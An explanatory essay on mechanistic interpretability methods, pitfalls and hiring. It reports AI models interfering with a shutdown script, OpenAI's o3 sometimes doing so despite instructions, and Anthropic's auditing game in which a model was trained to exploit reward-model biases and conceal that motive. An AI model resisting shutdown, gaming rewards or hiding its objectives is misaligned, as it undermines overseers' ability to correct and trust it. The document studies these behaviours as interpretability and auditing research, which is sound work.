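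The original method also left most of the computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the part of the activations that the replacement model fails to reproduce. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In another case study, on finding opposites of words, a crucial step seemed to work by changing where heads attend, and the graph didn't show it.

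### A model that resisted shutdown

Researchers sometimes need none of these tools. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several models working on maths problems had interfered with a script meant to shut their computer down. Many readers took this for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wanted to know whether self-preservation explained this behaviour in a Gemini model.

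The researchers started with the model's written reasoning, which was mostly about finishing the assigned problems. That suggested a more mundane explanation than self-preservation. The model had been told both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and the prompt didn't make clear which instruction came first. Rewriting the prompt to give the shutdown priority would test the two explanations, because a model trying to preserve itself should sometimes still resist, while a model confused by conflicting instructions should stop. When the researchers made this change, the resistance stopped.

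The rewritten prompt matters more here than the reasoning, since a model's account of itself can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. But their graph had shown two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Haiku gave its account after the fact, whereas Gemini wrote its reasoning before acting, but in both cases the text is only a source of hypotheses.

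The DeepMind result is narrow, since a model that obeys a clear instruction could still have some tendency to avoid shutdown that the instruction outweighs. Palisade also found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes interfered even when its prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, so muddled instructions may not explain every model's behavior. But the investigation took little effort, and a team that started by searching Gemini's activations for a "self-preservation" direction might well have found one that seemed to fit the label.

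### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started with a neuroscience theory called global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, and a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning by entering a shared "workspace". The researchers asked whether language models contain anything similar.

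They looked for representations with just one of the properties in the theory, that the model could put them into words. They built a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. The older logit lens often returns nonsense in early layers because it unembeds the activation directly, although the model doesn't use the same directions throughout. The new lens first translates the activation. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one token $t$ would change the final layer at that token and every later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

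$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then unembedding the result gives a ranked list of words. Averaging $J_\ell$ over many prompts removes the effects of how any one prompt uses a concept. For example, in a prompt that asks for the capital of France, a "France" vector raises the logit for "Paris". But hardly any prompts in a varied sample of a thousand ask for a capital, so averaging leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model say "France".

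When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers while the model was counting. "Halfway" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, so repeating the prompt or predicting the next word early can't explain it. In the final layers, the lens switched to showing the next word.

The words might also have been readable without having any effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, which they call the J-space, and found that the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic also says that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. The researchers say they were rather surprised that representations chosen only because the model could verbalise them had the other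 properties too.

Their most demanding test was of a prediction that the patterns in the word lists alone gave no reason to make. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training it to say different things in some situation should change how it behaves there, even when it doesn't say them. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

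The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Every activation can be written as many different combinations of the lens's vectors, so the researchers limited how many they combined, and they call the limit somewhat arbitrary. The brain's workspace also depends on signals looping back, which doesn't happen within a single run of a transformer. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

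Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey over several rounds in May and June, and that Anthropic's report was still changing, partly because of their questions. They italicised the passages about findings that came after their first draft. Published papers rarely show how sceptical readers changed the evidence. The work is only months old and comes from a company studying its own models, but the lens's readings on open models are available on Neuronpedia, so outsiders can start to check it.

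### Searching blind for a hidden objective

In all four cases the researchers chose the question and reported an investigation that worked. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, by contrast, one group planted the answer and others had to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the puzzle around reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models have biases, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. As Lindsey and colleagues summarise the design, the team first trained a language model on invented documents describing a study of such biases, for instance a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases but not others, and penalised it for mentioning the biases so that it wouldn't admit its motive when asked. The finished model also exploited the biases it hadn't been trained to exploit. When asked for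 a one-line poem, it added a rhyme about the poem roughly 85% of the time.

Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing the model's objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches through the training data.

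Lindsey and colleagues later found a clue inside this model, though they already knew the answer. It was a feature that, on ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed the invented study or its biases. The feature was also active on all 100 short questions and statements they gave the model in chat format. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about Paris in the rain, and one of the biases was about poems. An auditor who found this feature would want to know why a discussion of reward models should be relevant to every conversation.

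The game is one of the few direct tests of whether people can trace strange behaviour to its hidden cause, and three of the four teams did. It is weaker evidence about which skills or tools they needed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included the documents describing the biases, so the result can't separate the value of interpretability from the value of searching documents well. The fourth team's failure is also only weak evidence that access mattered, because if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance it would be that team. Real developers also seldom have documents that spell out what has gone wrong. Researchers have since set AI agents similar puzzles, which allows far more attempts.

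Even people who know a model's hidden objective can misattribute a particular behaviour to it. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Although this behaviour had started as part of the objective, Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to the answer. Most of the contribution came from general recipe features, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate.

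### Why researchers read examples one at a time

Most of these investigations depended on somebody looking closely at a few examples. Olah and Jermyn defend this way of working in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024). They think qualitative evidence may have to play a more central part in interpretability than people are used to in other fields, because young sciences often begin with it. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that, decades later, made quantitative tools possible, such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Chemists knew about spectral lines long before Bohr used them to explain electron orbits.

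Interpretability researchers have to find out what a feature does before they can decide what to count. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Haiku that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9. When they read the passages where it was active, many contained no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A researcher who scored the feature by how often it was active on arithmetic would have counted the citation as an error. But the model had to write the year of the volume next, which was 1995, and that is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the team swapped in the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

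Reading at this level of detail takes good tools. Lindsey and colleagues say their raw graphs were not particularly useful on their own, and they count the interactive viewer they built to explore them among their most important contributions. They also go further than many researchers would, calling qualitative investigation the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope's value depends on what people discover with it.

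People find patterns in almost anything, so a researcher who reads twenty passages looking for something they share will usually find it. The cases here are persuasive because the patterns were so specific that they were unlikely to arise by chance, as with five frequencies out of 56, and because each led to an intervention that could have failed. Explanations based only on reading examples have a poor record, and researchers have had to withdraw some that looked just as convincing.

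### What the published stories leave out

Researchers tidy their case histories before publishing them. Nanda described this on the AXRP podcast when Filan asked about an Anthropic paper on induction heads that Nanda had co-written. The paper sets out several lines of evidence. Nanda said that each was a polished investigation in its own right, and that the team had several times found major bugs that invalidated results and had to rerun experiments. There was no single moment of discovery. The team became confident in the explanation gradually, about one piece at a time, until it was sure enough to turn to confirming it.

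Filan asked whether a reader should be more impressed by six arguments than by three. Nanda suggested looking at what the arguments assume. Several of that paper's arguments depended on the same definition of an induction head, so a mistake in the definition would have weakened them all. Another relied on changing the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads. It added more because it didn't depend on deciding which heads counted as induction heads.

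Hindsight also makes a discovery look easier than it was. When Filan remarked that the modular-addition algorithm made a lot of sense once he had seen it, Nanda agreed that it now seemed obvious but insisted that it had been "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He didn't think it took a unique flash of inspiration, because a DeepMind researcher had come up with the same algorithm independently. Two people are not much evidence, and both were already strong researchers. Still, a beginner who reads the finished derivation in an hour, but finds nothing after a week of staring at weights herself, could easily conclude that she lacks some talent.

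Selection distorts case histories more than tidying does. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". If their estimate that the method works on about a quarter of prompts held for other people, a researcher who traced twenty prompts should expect to make sense of about five, and the published case studies would resemble only those five. Even if every published success is real, she can get the wrong idea of how often such work succeeds. She also can't learn from these cases when to give up, because they leave out prompts like the other fifteen. To learn that, she needs records that include failures, such as unedited research recordings or a test like the auditing game, where the organisers had to report the losing team along with the winners.

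## Explanations that looked right and failed a test

The explanations of modular addition and of Haiku's rhyme each passed an experiment that could have refuted them. Other explanations looked just as convincing but failed such an experiment. The most informative failures come from controlled tests, in which researchers apply a method to a case where they already know the answer or where there is nothing to find.

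### Patterns in the top examples

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often read the passages that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each coordinate of the vector as a neuron.

They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and sorted them by how strongly they activated neuron 221. The top questions asked what songs mean, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described events such as the Battle of Britain. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear but wrong explanation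 of the neuron.

To measure how common this was, the team had two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 27 of the 33 sets that scored highest along a random direction. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

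The patterns in the top sentences were real, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that the neuron meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change with the collection.

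Some of the patterns also came from the readers. At least one of the two people saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and the reader who reported the most patterns per set reported almost three times as many as the reader who reported the fewest.

Still, some directions in BERT have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the word-neuron pairs that the team checked, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's value rose. Chance would produce such a trend in a single collection only 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never.

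Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that raise the probability of one particular next token, argues that these should behave the same way whatever the topic, and takes its examples from varied text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

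### Meaning in networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. Someone who checks 1,000 SAE features for a link with some behaviour, at the usual 5% significance threshold, should expect about 50 to pass by chance.

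*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a harder version of the problem, which correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix. The researchers trained linear probes on BERT's activations to separate positive from negative film reviews, and every layer did much better than guessing. Then they repeated the whole procedure on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights, and counted how often a random network did at least as well as the real one:

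$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

If 7 of the 100 random networks had matched the real one, $p$ would be 8/101, or about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. No layer of the real BERT passed this test for sentiment.

A probe can do so well on a random network because the network still gives each word a consistent vector. The layers scramble those vectors, but the ones for "wonderful" and "dreadful" remain different, so the probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The probe's accuracy on BERT was real, but it doesn't show that BERT had learned to compute sentiment, because the probe could have inferred sentiment from the words alone.

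Some findings survive the control. When the same researchers probed for parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT still beat the random networks. They also probed a small model, Pythia-160M, for the latitude and longitude of places named in its input. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's later layers did clearly better than the random ones. Much of the location information was therefore already in the token vectors, and the trained layers improved on it somewhat.

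Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. Researchers often report the average score on such tests as evidence that their features are interpretable.

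In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, as one would expect if the earlier scores depended on consistent word vectors.

One feature from an untrained network shows what the score was measuring. The feature responded to the word "trainers", but its explanation began with "nouns denoting people who train others", which made it sound like a concept. Its top passages included one about trainers at a tennis club and another about Asics trainers, which are shoes.

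Heap and colleagues then measured whether each feature was active on one token or on many. In random networks, features were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on more tokens, and some were active on many tokens and well explained. The average score had hidden this difference. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one. In their smallest models, the trained network did do better on the ordinary scores.

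### Whether SAEs beat something simpler

Researchers can't normally check whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right ones are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on them, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries.

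When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it learned are wrong.

The test may be harsher than real conditions. If every active feature has a strength of 1, the other 19 interfere with a projection by about 0.44 in 100 dimensions. The same calculation gives 0.26 for the real model that Korznikov and colleagues studied, which has 2,304 dimensions, at a typical setting of 160 active entries. The type of SAE also matters. The fourth type, which uses a fixed number of entries for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

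For the real model, the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder, which decides when each dictionary entry is active, stayed random.

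| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results count against the measures more than against SAEs. The handicapped SAEs were only partly random, because they could still learn the parts that the researchers hadn't frozen. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned part of length 0.6, so it can still change a lot in training. But someone who reports 0.90 on interpretability as proof of good features has to explain why the handicapped versions reach 0.87.

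The other way to judge an SAE is to test it on a practical task and see whether a simpler method does as well. In *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similarly disappointing results with classifiers built on SAEs.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of the steering result. They argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs, because performance depends heavily on which feature the researcher selects and how she labels it. With their own selection and labelling procedure, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference method, LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights.

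Their procedure is supervised, meaning it uses labelled examples. That is reasonable for steering, but learning without labels was the main advantage of an SAE. A researcher who has labelled examples can subtract one average from another in a few seconds, so an SAE should have to outperform that method. When she doesn't yet know which concept to look for, she can't use subtraction, but an SAE can still suggest candidates, as it did for the auditors who searched for a model's hidden objective.

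### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Interventions can mislead researchers too, so trusting only interventions, and not what can be read from activations, doesn't solve the problem. An example with two coordinates is enough to show how.

Suppose a component's activation is $(a, b)$. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the input, and the second is always 0. Later parts of the network read only $b$, so the output is always 0. A researcher patches along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input whose activation is $(1, 0)$ into one whose activation is $(-1, 0)$. She computes both projections on $v$, which are 0.71 and −0.71, and adds the difference, 1.41, times $v$:

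$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Patching along $v$ changes the output from 0 to 1. A researcher might conclude that $v$ carries information about the input to the output, but nothing in the network does that. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is the same for every input. The patch uses the difference in the first coordinate to push the second to a value it never has on real inputs.

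If she had run the cruder experiment of replacing the whole activation, she would have got $(1, 0)$, and the output would have stayed at 0. A direction is suspect when replacing it changes the output but replacing the whole component does not.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model answers "Mary". According to earlier research, some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads then avoid the name in that position. The MLP in layer 8, between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

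The researchers trained a direction in this MLP's neurons so that patching in its value from a sentence with the two names swapped would push the model towards the wrong name. The patch worked surprisingly well, reducing the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7% on average. But when they patched the whole MLP, the logit difference rose by 8%.

This happens because the MLP has 3,072 neurons and a matrix that reduces their activity to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity never affect the output. These dimensions can still vary with the input, as $a$ did. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in the ignored dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching only the ignored part had no effect.

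They also trained a direction in the residual stream, where the signal should be according to the earlier research. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so on average the wrong name ended up with the higher logit. After they removed the ignored part of the direction, the reduction was still 127.5%. The same training method had therefore found a real signal in one place and an illusion in another, and only the extra experiments distinguished them.

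Defenders of the method can object to the word "illusion", and the toy example shows why. Replace the coordinates $a$ and $b$ with

$$p = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The output is now $(p - q)/\sqrt{2}$. Both $p$ and $q$ vary with the input and affect the output, but they are always equal, so their effects cancel. Patching along $v$ changes only $p$ and breaks the cancellation. In this description, the patched direction does carry information about the input, and the two descriptions are equally correct mathematically.

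Makelov and colleagues accept this about their toy network, but reply that in a real model the change of axes would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, so researchers can't switch descriptions as freely. They also expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components, and think it implausible that all those MLPs contain signals that exactly cancel. Under either description, the successful patch shows only that a researcher can change the answer through this MLP, not that the model normally produces its answer that way.

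### Two circuits for one behaviour

Sometimes an explanation passes a test that several incompatible explanations would also pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network takes an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1.

One researcher ablates B by setting it to 0. The network still gives the right output for both inputs, so she reports that A is the circuit. Another ablates A and reports B. A third keeps both. All three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are the same size.

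A different intervention, setting A to 1 while the input is 0, changes the network's output to 1. This refutes the circuit that contains only B, which predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

The intervention to try is obvious in this example, but in a large model the backup may work only in some contexts, and the researcher doesn't know where to look. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive studies of toy models found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and even found explanations for random networks.

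Causal abstraction tests whether a network and an algorithm respond the same way to swapped activations. It is stricter than ablation, and both of the one-component circuits here fail it. But the researcher chooses how to match the algorithm's variables to places in the network, and if she allows complicated enough matchings, even a random network can pass.

According to the paper, simplicity often fails to narrow several explanations that fit equally well down to one. Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm, and that simplicity should identify it, therefore need other evidence that singles it out. Researchers who care only whether an explanation is useful can accept several, provided they don't rely on one of them in a situation where the explanations disagree.

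### Six checks

Each of these failures suggests a check that would have exposed it, and none of the checks would have exposed them all.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same method on a network with random weights | An explanation that comes from the input text or from the method itself | A property that training put in the network but that the network doesn't use |
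| Try a simple method on the same task | A complicated tool that adds nothing | A fault that both methods share, such as French texts that are all longer than the English ones |
| Test on data from another source | A pattern that exists in only one collection of text | A coincidence that runs through every collection the researcher tried |
| Read examples chosen at random | A label that fits only the most extreme examples | An accurate label for something that has no effect on the output |
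| Write down a rival explanation and find an experiment that separates the two | An explanation that is only one of several that fit | A rival that nobody thought of |
| Predict a result before running the experiment | A story adjusted to fit the results | A wrong explanation that predicts the same result |

How a researcher runs a check matters as much as which check she chooses. Machine learning researchers usually test on a random held-out part of their dataset. That would not have helped with neuron 221, because the top questions in a held-out part of the Quora collection would probably have been about songs too. The problem showed up only on text from another source.

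Reading only the top ten examples can mislead in a similar way, because ten questions are about one in 16,000 of those in the Quora dataset. A researcher who has labelled a neuron "questions about songs" should also read questions from the middle of its activation range and some song questions that barely activate it.

The easiest control to run can be too weak. Shuffling the labels of the film reviews and retraining the probe takes seconds, and shows what the probe would score by guessing. Both the real BERT and the random copies would pass this test easily, so only a comparison between them shows how much training contributed. For probes, this comparison takes little compute because the researcher only needs to run the random networks, and 20 of them are enough to reach a $p$ of 1/21, or 0.048. SAEs take more compute, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one powerful graphics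 processor for each SAE they trained.

The useful predictions are the ones that a rival explanation contradicts. A researcher could have correctly predicted that patching the trained direction in GPT-2's MLP would change the answer, because she had trained the direction to do that. Her explanation also implied that patching the whole MLP should push the answer the same way, which she hadn't trained for, and this turned out to be false.

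Even a genuine prediction needs to be compared with a baseline. The invented researcher with the French summaries correctly predicted the language of 88 out of 100 new summaries. If only 12 of them had been in French, someone who predicted English every time would also have been right 88 times. The researcher should report how many of the French summaries she predicted, and how many of the summaries she expected to be in French came out in English.

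Running all six checks on every plot would be a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and its recommendations fit Nanda's separation of exploration from understanding. Once a researcher believes her hunch, she should start with the check for the method that produced it. If she got it from reading top examples, she needs to look at different text, and if she got it from patching a direction, she needs to patch the whole component.

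### How often published explanations fail

These experiments don't measure how often published explanations fail to replicate. The researchers chose methods they had reason to suspect, so counting the failures would overstate the problem. Several of the failures also concern the measures used to score explanations, and a feature from a trained model can have a correct label even if its score is uninformative.

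Published papers are a poor guide to how often explanations fail, because researchers rarely write up the ones that do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits often fail to carry over to new settings and change with small experimental choices. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

To estimate how often published explanations fail, researchers would have to choose explanations regardless of how doubtful they look, then rerun the experiments on new prompts with the missing controls. Beginners who rerun published experiments for practice, as Nanda recommends, would help if they reported the explanations that held up as well as those that didn't.

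## What employers ask for

Employers may also favour applicants who have repeated a published experiment. When Olah was recruiting for Anthropic's interpretability team in July 2023, he wanted people with deep experience in science or engineering and some real engagement with mechanistic interpretability, such as repeating a published result. Most of the team had come from other fields, including physics, biology, neuroscience and data visualisation. One member had been an astronomer until about a year earlier.

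Anthropic and its competitors have since published many job advertisements, which they revise without notice. Readers can compare archived copies from different days line by line, but a change could have happened on any day between two copies.

### Scientist and engineer

In April 2024, Anthropic was advertising for research scientists and research engineers, and both advertisements listed the same four duties: developing methods for reverse engineering language models, designing and running experiments, building infrastructure, and communicating results. Anthropic wanted scientists with a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability. For the engineering job, advertised as *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, it mainly wanted significant software engineering experience, and applicants needed only to want to learn more about interpretability.

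The list of what makes a good scientist still had the same wording in March 2026. Anthropic wants people who enjoy working in teams, are comfortable with "messy experimental science", and like writing up their results even when they found nothing. It expects every member of the team to write code, run experiments and interpret them. Python is the only technical skill it lists as required.

The application form is stricter than this list. It asks for a link to publications or other research outputs, and directs applicants who have none to the engineering job. A physicist with ten papers and a small interpretability project therefore fits the scientist role, but a self-taught programmer with the same project and nothing published does not.

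Pay for scientists and engineers has also diverged. In January 2026, Anthropic offered both $315,000 to $560,000 a year. By the end of March, the range for scientists had risen to $350,000 to $850,000, while in April the range for engineers was unchanged.

### How the engineering job changed

The engineering advertisement has changed much more than the one for scientists:

| | April 2024 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
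|---|---|---|---|
| Software experience | "Significant" | 5 to 10 or more years | 5 to 10 or more years |
| Research experience | Not mentioned | Some, on empirical AI projects | None required |
| Experiments | Design and run them | Implement and analyse them | Build the systems that researchers run them on |
| Safety work | Not mentioned | Build tools that help other teams make models safer | Help bring interpretability into safety audits with deadlines |

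Anthropic's January 2026 listing had the same duties and requirements as its June 2025 one. The later 2026 version dropped the request for research experience, which the 2024 version hadn't included either, so in that respect Anthropic went back to its earlier position.

In April 2026, Anthropic told applicants that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck. It had predicted this in June 2024 in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, when it was looking for at least five senior engineers for a team of 18. In April 2024, it had said superposition had changed from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". That now looks too optimistic, since researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the right features.

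The engineers' duties no longer included running experiments, and the optional skills became more specialised. In January, Anthropic listed "GPUs or Pytorch" as useful experience. By April it was listing memory management, parallelism and the speed of running models. Engineers therefore needed less research experience but more knowledge of how companies train and run very large models.

The other new element is the safety audit, which examines a model for dangerous or hidden behaviour. The "this is a test" vector that Lindsey's team used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably a fair example of what interpretability adds to an audit. Subtracting a vector is easy on GPT-2 Small, and a week's delay does no harm. On a new commercial model, someone has to make the subtraction work across a full set of test conversations, and the result is much less useful after the company has released the model.

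### Editing activations in a large model

A hook works well when a model runs on one machine, as GPT-2 Small does. Companies run their large models on software called an inference stack, which spreads each model over many chips and processes many conversations at once. This software is built for speed, so it may have no convenient place to insert a hook. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore maintains its own version of the stack, in which researchers can change activations partway through a run.

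Spreading a model over several chips complicates even simple linear algebra. Take the activation $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and the direction $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, whose dot product is 2.2. Suppose one chip holds the first two coordinates and another holds the third. To ablate the direction, each chip computes its part of the dot product, 0.6 on the first and 1.6 on the second. The chips then have to exchange these numbers and add them before either can subtract anything. If the engineer leaves out the exchange, each chip subtracts using only its own part:

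$$(2,\ 1 - 0.6 \times 0.6,\ 2 - 1.6 \times 0.8) = (2,\ 0.64,\ 0.72)$$

The projection on $d$ is now 0.96 instead of zero. The code runs without an error, and the researcher concludes that removing the direction had only a modest effect.

Processing conversations in batches can also cause errors. A researcher may put 32 steered and 32 unsteered conversations in the same batch. If her code adds the steering vector to the whole batch, the comparison group gets it too, and she finds no difference between the groups.

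Google DeepMind had similar difficulties. One of its interpretability researchers worked with Gemini's safety team to use the model's internals against violations of its safety policies. He first had to solve infrastructure problems in Gemini's highly optimised inference code, and his colleagues can now reuse that work for other projects. One planned use was linear probes that detect when somebody is using a deployed model for cyberattacks. A linear probe needs very little mathematics, so most of the work in a project like this is engineering.

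### Storing and shuffling activations

Training an SAE requires a great many activations. Anthropic's team had 100 billion by the time it was writing its 2023 paper on a small transformer. At one kilobyte each, they filled 100 terabytes, far more than fits in one computer's memory.

The activations also have to be in random order. Neighbouring activations usually come from the same passage, and an SAE trained on them in sequence could learn patterns that depend on the order. The team's first method divided the output among many jobs, each of which read all the data to find its share. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes, shuffling 100 terabytes takes 1,000 jobs, which together read 100,000 terabytes. Anthropic says this method took days.

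The replacement shuffles the data in three passes. In the first pass, each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 gigabytes, shuffles it, and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, but that terabyte still needs shuffling. The second pass splits each terabyte into 100 groups of 10 gigabytes in the same way. Each group fits in memory, so the third pass loads and shuffles it. Together, the passes read 300 terabytes.

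Shuffling is harder with a bigger model because its activations are longer. If a model has 8,192 numbers in its residual stream at each token, and each number takes two bytes, 100 billion activations take up 1.6 petabytes, which would need a fourth pass. The method came from another company's blog post, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that faster ones exist. They chose it because it was good enough for them to stop thinking about shuffling. They also avoid building much infrastructure for a research idea until it shows signs of working. Similarly, Nanda advises writing careful code only when many results will depend on it.

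Another system prepares the examples that researchers read when they label features. It goes through 100 million tokens and, for each of millions of features, keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, plus ten times as many random tokens that activate it. Many jobs each process a slice of the text and keep their own lists, which a later step merges. The merged list of top tokens is exact, because any token in the top twenty overall must also be in the top twenty for its slice.

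Even the random examples can't make up for a narrow collection of text. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe such a case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where they studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter. Based on the displayed examples, some features seemed to be specifically about making bombs. But when Chen and Lindsey wrote more varied prompts, one of these features was more active on a username containing "bombayrocks" than on any of the displayed examples. An engineer who chooses the text for such a system influences what researchers believe about millions of features, and could mislead a whole team by never doubting an explanation.

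### Anthropic's advice to applicants

The same set of updates includes *So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, by Sam Zimmerman, which Anthropic recommends to applicants for the scientist job. Zimmerman addresses engineers and academics separately because each group tends to lack the other's strengths.

He says engineers often need to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning and on the unfamiliar demands of basic science. Academics have often had little exposure to large, complicated codebases or to fast research in teams. He advises them to write clean code that runs reasonably fast and to get used to working on shared code. He also suggests fixing bugs, adding features or writing tests for a mature open-source project. Many projects label some tasks as suitable for a first contribution.

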